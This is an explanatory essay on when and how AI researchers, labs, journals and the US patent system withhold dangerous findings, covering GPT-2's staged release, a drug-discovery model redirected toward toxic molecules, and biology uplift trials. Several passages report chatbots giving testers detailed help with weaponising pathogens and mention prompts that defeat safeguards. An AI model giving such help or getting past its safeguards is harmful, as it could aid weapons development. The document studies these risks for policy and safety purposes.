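# Withholding dangerous AI findings: researcher restraint, ethics review and patent secrecy orders

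## What can be withheld, and who can withhold it

Artificial intelligence researchers have traditionally published their ideas, their experiments and often their code. Some findings could help someone cause serious harm, such as a method that makes a model better at breaking into computers or a prompt that reliably strips a chatbot of its safeguards. Publication restraint is the choice to delay, shorten, limit or refuse publication because of that risk. Researchers and their laboratories can make that choice about their own work, and conferences and journals can make it about the papers they review. If an invention is in a patent application, the United States government can issue a secrecy order that forbids the inventor to disclose it at all.

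A technology is dual-use if people can turn it to both beneficial and harmful ends. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to AI systems and to the knowledge of how to design them. Here, "AI insight" means knowledge of how to build, improve or misuse an AI system, as distinct from the trained system itself. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The definition specifies true information because a recipe that works is much more dangerous than one that fails.

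Scientists who test whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons face information hazards in their own work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), running such a test or publishing its results could break national security law or the weapons conventions. So researchers often measure how much AI helps with harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. This leaves more uncertainty about how large the danger is.

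### The parts of a finding

The owner of a finding can release some parts of it and withhold others. The most basic part is the fact that a result exists, since a rival who learns only that something works knows it is worth trying. The method is how to get the result, and source code is the method written as a program. Data is the material a model learns from, or the measurements behind a claim. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone with the weights and a little code to run them has the model. Instructions for misuse are the working prompts, templates and lists of targets that someone could use to act on the finding immediately.

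Researchers already publish some parts of a study and withhold others. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how outsiders can influence the answers of AI search engines through posts on public platforms. The researchers published the measurements but withheld their templates for generating such posts. They reasoned that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how, whereas defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first.

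Authors also leave out code for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as because it is messy or their employer owns it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Of the 27 papers that released source code or prompts, 19 acknowledged the dual-use problem, compared with only 12 of the 27 that released neither. These counts suggest that many authors who withheld material were not thinking about misuse, or at least did not write about it.

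An owner can also release what a model produced while withholding the model. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at the two AI companies thought some of their internal models were too dangerous to release. Relaying the same story, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. In both cases, the mathematics was released without the model's weights.

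### Why locking up a model leaves the insight free

The Transformer clearly illustrates the difference between a model and an insight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a new neural network design that relied entirely on attention, a mechanism that calculates how much each word in a text bears on the others. These networks translated better than older designs and took much less time to train.

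If Google had published "Attention Is All You Need", its paper introducing the Transformer, but guarded every model it trained with the method, it would have protected only those models. Any laboratory with enough chips and text could still have read the paper and trained its own Transformer, as OpenAI did with its GPT models (the T stands for Transformer). To keep rivals from building such models, Google would have had to withhold the paper.

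Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the weights as the end product of that spending. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's abilities without doing the research, and can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. But the thief does not get a full account of how to train the next model.

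Someone who learns an insight still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model, but the insight can make that model and every later one cheaper to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for insights that could let people train powerful models with fewer resources, and rates their security as probably more neglected than that of weights. Insights are also harder to guard than weights, which are one very large file that a company can keep on its own machines. An insight may be short enough to state in a sentence, and everyone who worked on it can remember it.

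American law may also treat source code and weights differently. Courts have given source code some free-speech protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas with each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that weights deserve less because they are instructions to a machine, not a message from one person to another.

### How a finding gets out

A finding can reach the public by several routes, and different people control each of them.

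| Route | When the finding comes out | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, a paper its authors post online before any review | The day they post it | The researchers and their employer |
| Conference or journal paper | After review, often months later | The researchers and their employer before submission; the venue during review |
| Patent publication | Normally 18 months after the first filing | The applicant, by dropping the application or asking for no publication; the state, by secrecy order |
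| Product | At launch, or when outsiders work out how it functions | The company |
| Staff who change jobs | Whenever somebody leaves | The old employer, through contracts and trade-secret law |

US law, as reproduced in *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), requires the office to keep a patent application confidential at first and to publish it promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing on which the applicant relies. An applicant can ask the office not to publish, but only by certifying that no application on the same invention has been or will be filed in a country that publishes at 18 months. Even then, the file becomes public if the office grants the patent.

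The Transformer took several of these routes at once. Google first filed for a US patent on 23 May 2017, according to the Canadian record of the invention, *Patent 3144674 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023). The preprint of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) appeared in June, and the conference paper followed later that year. The Canadian application opened to the public on 29 November 2018, 18 months and six days after the first filing. The US patent office published the US application the same month and granted the patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), in July 2020.

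By the time the patent application was published, the preprint had been online for about 17 months. A patent official who wanted to stop the Transformer would have had only weeks to act before the preprint appeared. The conference organisers could have refused the paper, but its contents were already public. Only the researchers and Google had much chance of withholding the method, and even their control was weakening, since two of the eight authors gave addresses outside Google on the conference paper.

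### Patents and trade secrets

A company can try to protect a valuable AI insight with a patent, which normally requires making it public, or by keeping it as a trade secret.

A patent requires the inventor to explain the invention publicly and in return gives them the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling it. USPTO's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications* says the explanation is required so that everybody can have the invention once the patent expires. Under the U.S. Code's *Specification* section, an application must describe the invention in writing, explain how to make and use it clearly enough that a person skilled in the field could do so (enablement), and give the best way of carrying it out that the inventor has in mind (best mode). This is a problem for hazardous AI methods, because an application that meets these requirements gives skilled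 readers working instructions.

Trade-secret law instead protects information that its owner keeps secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including methods and program code. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The owner files nothing with the patent office, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

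Trade secret law is weak because it only forbids getting the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of confidence. Anyone may legally buy the product and work out how it functions, or arrive at the same idea independently. Unlike a patent owner, the owner of a trade secret cannot sue an independent inventor.

Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, facts that an employee memorised on the job may count as trade secrets, but these are distinct from the employee's personal skills. An engineer who leaves a company may take a talent for training networks but not the company's particular recipe. The line between the two is not always obvious, perhaps not even to the engineer.

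### Who decides, and with what force

The researcher is the first to decide whether to withhold a finding, and usually does so voluntarily. In a company, the employer can overrule that decision, and some employers have elaborate procedures for doing so. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. These rules were meant to protect Google's competitive position, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). According to another summary of the report, Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the withheld work included results that made Google's own models look weak. One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting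 out the Transformer paper for general use ..." a remark repeated in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

A laboratory would use these same tools to hold back a dangerous finding, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose they serve in a given case. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide each case. The committee would include at least the lead investigator, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the field. Its members would sign a public log entry, while the sensitive content stayed private. The proposal has no track record by which to judge it.

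A conference or journal has less power than a laboratory over what becomes public. Its reviewers can ask for cuts or reject a paper, which puts real pressure on a young researcher who needs the publication. But they cannot recall a preprint or stop the authors from publishing elsewhere.

Only the state can threaten people with prison for disclosure. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the patent commissioner to order secrecy and withhold the patent if the head of an interested agency believes that publication might harm national security. This rule covers inventions in which the government has a property interest, and a related rule covers private ones. Under the Code, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The ban covers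 the invention and material information about it, so it applies to a preprint or a conference talk as well as the patent application.

### How the debate began, 2018 to 2019

AI research was open by default for reasons that many researchers would still defend. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, named two: openness spreads the benefits of research widely and lets researchers build on one another's work. Researchers were so attached to openness that in 2018 they publicly protested against plans to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a closed-access journal. By then, leading conferences were moving towards open review and asking authors for their code and data.

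*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites two precedents from biology for restricting what scientists share: the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and the dispute that began in 2011 over experiments with the H5N1 bird flu virus.

The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues brought the question to AI. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, and it grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. They asked whether some research, for example on computer security, should go through a risk assessment before publication, and whether requiring one would be premature. They also suggested studying "central access", in which customers use a system through its provider without seeing the technical details, and the sharing of sensitive results among a chosen set of trusted organisations. They had modest expectations for all of these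 measures, and thought limits on the spread of code would probably never work completely because well-funded attackers can resort to espionage. They also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition, a warning that seems apt given the DeepMind reports.

The argument became heated in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 straight away. Some researchers supported the decision, and others called it futile or a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya attributed the disagreement to differences in three beliefs. The first is about risk. Openness may help malicious people cause harm, but secrecy may concentrate power in a few rich laboratories and countries. The second is about whether restraint works. If another group will soon release the same thing, withholding achieves little unless the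 delay gives defenders time to prepare. The third is about the future. People who expect far more dangerous systems soon have reason to build the habits and institutions of restraint early, even if the current system is harmless.

Events have strengthened the worried side's case on that third belief. In 2019 a sceptic could reasonably say that no existing model justified the trouble. By November 2026, if Mills' sources are right, employees of two leading laboratories were saying that their own models did.

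## Deciding whether a finding is dangerous enough to withhold

A researcher with a worrying result has to compare how much it would help attackers with how much it would help the people trying to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to make that comparison for AI research. It takes the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun favours the attacker or the defender, and applies it to an item of knowledge. The paper's factors cover the first five questions below. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the last, the loss to science.

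1. Who could misuse the finding?
2. What do those people still lack?
3. Would they get the finding anyway?
4. Can defenders use it?
5. How fast and how widely could a fix spread?
6. What would science lose by silence?

If nobody could misuse the finding, or everyone who might misuse it already has it, the researcher can usually publish without further assessment, so checking these two points first saves work.

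### What an attacker gains

A finding helps attackers only if they find it, understand it and can supply whatever the paper leaves out. Working code may be all they need, whereas a theoretical result may require months of engineering and a lot of computing power. Some defensive research also helps attackers. For example, forgers can learn what to avoid from the design of a fake-text detector.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the whole family of methods that a paper belongs to, because later work may fix the weaknesses of one model. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics objected that its text was too hard to steer to be of much use for disinformation. Other researchers soon built CTRL and Grover, language models that could write text to fit details such as an article's title.

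Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery themselves or hear about it from other attackers. A rival laboratory might also be about to publish, but Shevlane and Dafoe think the researcher should disregard that and ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each laboratory could justify publishing on the grounds that another would publish anyway.

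Publishing a dangerous finding helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A government with its own AI researchers may gain little, and so may a person who cannot program.

Different parts of a finding help different groups. A deep insight helps strong groups that were close to reaching it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper, and weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model. So a researcher who publishes the insight but withholds the code mainly hinders less skilled attackers, who may or may not be the group to worry about.

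### What a defender gains

Publication can give defenders an idea for a solution or only warn them of a problem. The researcher also has to ask what defenders would have known anyway. A warning is valuable when the paper points to one of many hidden weaknesses in a system, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. In AI, the defenders are often large companies, many of which employ researchers who could well have reached the same insight on their own.

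Once defenders know of the problem, somebody has to work on a solution, and one has to be possible. Whether it is possible depends on whether the weakness is superficial or built into the way the system works, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. The solution then has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but a fix that requires millions of people to buy new hardware or change their habits will spread slowly, if at all.

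Nearly all these points favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less. Security researchers therefore commonly tell the software's maker first and the public afterwards.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems, which let one key open many locks in a hotel or office. A computer security researcher published the weakness in 2003, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint would greatly help a country that wants a bomb but wouldn't help anyone build a better bunker.

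### Why software is a poor guide to AI

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated the model and published their version, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news, released the code, arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

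Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which people will continue to do. Researchers can warn the public about fake text or speech, but people who heed the warning may also start to distrust what is true.

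Automatic detection is a limited safeguard. When Grover's makers filtered its articles through their own detector, those that passed were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for faked voices might work in a laboratory, but using it could mean monitoring telephone calls and flagging innocent ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They argued from examples rather than measurements, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Some AI findings also look much more like software flaws than their examples do. If a researcher finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a chatbot running on a company's own servers, the company can change the system for every user at once. The same problem is harder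 to fix in a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can update all the copies.

Even a clear answer about security would not settle whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe left accidents, wider effects such as unemployment and military instability, and every benefit of openness other than security out of their analysis. Those benefits include economic growth, faster science and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe meant their result to be one input to the decision, and a researcher who relied on it alone would withhold too much.

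### When the kind of hazard changes the decision

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can do harm. Many of his categories, such as the risk of spoiling a film, are irrelevant to AI research, but a few would change what a researcher does.

The most useful distinction is between a data hazard and an idea hazard. In a data hazard, the danger is in the specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so an author can remove them and publish the rest. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous because a capable reader can work out the details alone. Cutting the methods section then achieves little, and the choice is closer to publishing the whole finding or withholding all of it.

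An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea that was already public. Attackers have many ways of doing harm to choose from, and a paper that singles out the best one saves them the search. This weakens the common defence that "it's all on the internet already". But clumsy secrecy also attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

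Some findings are dangerous even when the researcher has no particular attacker in mind. Bostrom calls it a development hazard when progress in a field creates capabilities that could lead to harm, whoever has them. A cheaper way to train every kind of model might be an example. A researcher who asked only who could misuse it would overlook accidents and probably underestimate the risk.

Bostrom also gave reasons not to withhold information too readily. Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception may weaken them, a risk he called a norm hazard. Secrecy policies have often served special interests. In many cases, he thought, the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so much larger than the harm.

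### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory finds a weakness in a widely used kind of AI system. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance that somebody misuses the weakness is 1% if the laboratory says nothing and 4% if it publishes, but publishing also shows defenders how to fix the problem. An attack on unprotected systems would do 1,000 units of harm, and the fix reduces that harm in proportion to the share of targets it reaches.

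If the laboratory withholds the finding, there is a 1% chance of an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. If it publishes, the chance of an attack is 4%, but the harm depends on how many targets the fix reaches. If the fix reaches 60% of targets, an attack would do 400 units of harm, so the expected harm is 16 units and publishing is worse than withholding. If the fix reaches 80%, an attack would do 200 units of harm, so the expected harm is 8 units and publishing is better. The two choices are equal when the fix reaches 75%.

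In general, with $p_0$ as the chance of misuse if the finding stays secret and $p_1$ as the chance if it comes out, the fix has to reach a share of targets equal to

$$f^* = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

The break-even point does not depend on the size of the harm. It is the same for a weakness ten times as destructive, although a wrong decision about that weakness does ten times as much harm. The size of the harm does matter once the benefits to science are counted. With the fix at 60%, publication reduces security by 6 units, so a benefit of more than 6 units would justify it. If an attack would do 10,000 units of harm, the benefit would have to exceed 60.

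The break-even point is very sensitive to the two probabilities:

| Chance of misuse if withheld | Chance of misuse if published | Share of targets the fix must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 4% | 75% |
| 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% | 87.5% |

The timing of an attack also matters. Suppose the fix eventually reaches 80% of targets, but an attack is equally likely to come early, when only 20% have it, or late. The average protection is then 50%, and the expected harm from publishing is 20 units, twice that of withholding. The example also assumes that nobody gets the fix unless the laboratory publishes. If a private warning to the system's makers would protect half the targets, the expected harm of withholding falls to 5 units, and publishing matches that only if it protects 87.5% of targets.

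The probability that a finding will be misused is much harder to estimate than how quickly a software maker's users will install an update, because catastrophic attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record of them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the warnings about AI and biological weapons as resting on limited evidence. It quotes David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, as saying that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the skill. A finding that gave them the skill might therefore make attacks much more likely, but nobody can estimate how much more likely from past attacks.

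### How much AI helps would-be attackers

Researchers have instead measured how much AI improves people's performance on tasks related to an attack, mostly in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading chatbots of the time, without the companies' safety filters.

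Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The chatbot users also tended to get further before they failed.

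Chatbots made a much bigger difference when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (range 2.63 to 6.87). Those with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. However, the groups were small. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 others did the coding tasks, typically one each.

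Because the studies disagree, a researcher using the break-even formula could defend either publishing or withholding by choosing which study to rely on. The figures below rest on the very rough assumption that publication would multiply the chance of misuse by the same factor as chatbots multiplied success. On the laboratory estimate, a fix would have to reach about 30% of targets for publication to break even, though the data are consistent with anything from none to 62%. On the computer-based estimate, it would have to reach 76%, with a range from 62% to 85%.

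A common explanation for why the chatbots helped so little in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the chatbots often gave plausible but wrong answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) also found frequent bad advice in the participants' transcripts, and they report that the accuracy of chatbot advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026.

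If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result is already going out of date. Citing it as evidence about the models of late 2026 would be unwise. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, produced both analyses, the first jointly with the think-tank RAND.

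The companies argue instead that attackers could get the information anyway. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies said that several chatbots had given them detailed help with turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. One of the testers, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask, which suggests that it did more than speed up a search. Jasper Götting of SecureBio similarly argues in Transformer that chatbots can now assemble the pieces on request for someone who would probably fail to find and assemble them alone.

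These studies measure how much a model helps people, but a researcher with a paper needs to know how much the paper would add, which can be very different. A published method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards adds, at most, the help that the safeguards were blocking. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, so such a paper would have added almost nothing for them. It would add more where companies have since made the safeguards work.

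Novices may also be the wrong group to study for some findings. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, that can increasingly predict results that once required laboratory trial and error. A paper about such a model would be most useful to trained biologists, but neither trial included them.

Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security whether to publish their results. The board assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a seat on the board.

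### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons invited it to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," Fabio Urbina and three co-authors wrote in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The company's generative model designed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For the conference, the researchers set it to favour toxic molecules instead.

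In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic. The researchers did not synthesize any of them.

They published the result as a warning and withheld the details of the method, which they showed only to the journal's reviewers. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, reports that the Swiss laboratory approved the paper before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut details that the researchers had left in after censoring the paper themselves. Publication took five months, and the paper came out by accident before anyone had told the researchers.

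The case looks different under each of the six questions. The people who could misuse the finding were those who already knew some chemistry and could run such software. They still lacked much of what they would need to turn a list of predicted molecules into a weapon. Many of them could have done the same thing without the paper, because similar software was freely available. But they might not have had the idea, which had not occurred even to specialists with decades of experience. In Bostrom's terms, the authors removed the data hazard but left the idea hazard.

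For defenders, the paper was valuable as a warning. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies, and Filippa Lentzos, a co-author who works there, told Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it could be a useful starting point for policy. The researchers' own surprise suggests that other companies needed the warning too. But there was no quick fix. The measures Ekins lists, such as ethics training, waiting lists and controlled access to models, spread slowly and cannot recall software that people have already downloaded.

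Withholding the paper would have deprived science of little new chemistry, but policymakers would have lost a vivid example. On balance, publishing a trimmed warning seems defensible, mainly because the paper added so little to what a capable attacker could already do. The evidence that it helped defenders is thinner. Ekins reports invitations from the White House and from a workshop connected with the international chemical weapons watchdog, a telephone call from the FBI and wide press coverage. These show that the paper drew attention, but not that it made anyone safer. Ekins himself has asked whether it should have been published.

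### Do authors exaggerate the danger?

Critics of such warnings suspect that researchers exaggerate the danger, either because they are sincerely alarmed or because alarm brings attention. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Research on drug design gives him some support. In *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (2025) write that generative AI has yet to show clear and consistent value in finding new drugs. If the molecules it proposes often fail as drugs, it would be wrong to assume that every poison it proposes would work.

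Retelling makes the problem worse. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment as showing that the model could design thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX, without saying that the toxicity was predicted.

Experts can overestimate danger even when they have no paper to promote. Hong and colleagues report that 5.2% of the people with chatbots completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, whereas specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% before the results were known.

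The best reply to von Csefalvay is to narrow the claim. *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published evidence that a tool for designing medicines was easy to redirect to harmful use. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer drug research, argues that this ease is the hazard, whether or not any particular molecule is toxic. That argument answers von Csefalvay on who could misuse the method, but he is still largely right about how much those people would lack.

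Researchers do not always err on the side of alarm either. Bostrom expected scholars to favour their own field, and he considered, among other responses, letting less prejudiced outsiders help decide which knowledge to promote. In the Urbina case, the authors had already censored themselves, but outsiders still found more to cut.

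## Choosing what to withhold and for how long

A researcher who decides that a finding is too dangerous to publish in full has several options besides publishing nothing. Most real cases combine two or three of those below.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The whole finding, until a set date | Scientists and defenders wait | Somebody leaks or rediscovers it before the date |
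| Removing key details | The working recipe | Other researchers cannot check the work or build on it | A skilled reader fills in the gap |
| Staged release | The strongest versions | Users make do with weaker ones | Outsiders copy or leak the strongest version early |
| Managed access | The full material, from anyone unchecked | Checking takes staff, and honest outsiders miss out | An approved user passes it on, or an intruder gets in |
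| Coordinated disclosure | The details of a flaw, until a fix is ready | The public stays exposed without knowing it | The people warned cannot fix it in time |
| Proof without the method | The method | Nobody can learn from it | The announcement sends rivals looking for the method |

### How long a secret lasts

All of these options work only while nobody else has the finding. To estimate how long that will be, suppose that other people rediscover findings of this kind at a constant rate, and that they take a time $T$ on average. In any short interval, the chance of rediscovery is then the length of the interval divided by $T$, however long the secret has already lasted. Multiplying the chances of getting through every interval up to time $t$ gives the chance that the secret lasts that long:

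$$P(t) = e^{-t/T}$$

The table uses $T = 12$ months. Its last column is the average time until the delay ends or somebody rediscovers the finding, whichever comes first. This average is $T(1 - e^{-t/T})$.

| Length of delay | Chance that the secret lasts | Average secrecy gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.78 | 2.7 months |
| 6 months | 0.61 | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 0.37 | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 0.14 | 10.4 months |

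A 24-month delay is eight times as long as a 3-month delay but keeps a finding secret only about four times as long on average. Even never publishing keeps it secret for only 12 months on average. That time is useful while defenders are installing a fix. If they need six months, they have a 61% chance of finishing before anyone rediscovers the finding. Delaying publication after they finish has drawbacks and no benefit.

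The rate of rediscovery is often not constant. If twice as many equally good teams start looking, $T$ halves, and an announcement can attract far more teams than that. The rate also rises as a field advances, because a result that was out of reach last year may be obvious after a few related papers or with better AI tools. A secret can also leak. If a leak would also take 12 months on average, the chance that the secret lasts three months falls from 0.78 to 0.61.

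The researcher usually does not know $T$ either. Suppose the finding is equally likely to be easy, with a mean of 2 months, or hard, with a mean of 22. The average is still 12 months, but a 3-month delay now has a 0.55 probability of holding, and a 24-month delay 0.17. A finding that stays secret for the first few months is probably one of the hard ones, so it makes sense to set a short delay and then review it.

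### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 and released the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions and the training data. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI did not decide to release the model in stages until May, when it put out the medium version, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model, with 1,558 million, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, says the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also shared models with outside research partners.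 In August, it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change its plan to release the full model.

Critics had called the policy futile, and there was some evidence for their view. CSET reports that several researchers replicated all or part of the model during those months, and that one of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he intended to publish his version in defiance of the policy.

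When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so and no cases of it. It conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate such models without its help. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect and that, as with Grover, detectors improved when trained on that text. Defenders without early access therefore lacked the examples they needed to train their detectors.

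The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because misuse did not appear even though replication was possible throughout, but nobody can rule out the first. OpenAI used the time for research on detection and bias, but its reports do not show that the delay from February to November gave any defence the time it needed to be ready. Its better argument was that the field should practise restraint before more dangerous models arrived.

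A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. It also notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The developer also chooses who gets early access, so a tester who publishes embarrassing results may fear being left out next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to make that choice.

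### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences that resemble known threats, such as the gene for a toxin. AI tools for protein design can rewrite a sequence, so they might be used to design a dangerous protein that the software does not recognise.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The Microsoft-led team used an open-source AI tool to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands went undetected. The researchers then worked with the companies to write and install patches, and in a second trial the screening systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

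*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, after the patches were in place. The paper described the weakness and the repair, but the researchers put sensitive data under managed access instead of posting it. Biosecurity specialists with a good reason can request the data, though even honest applicants have to wait for approval.

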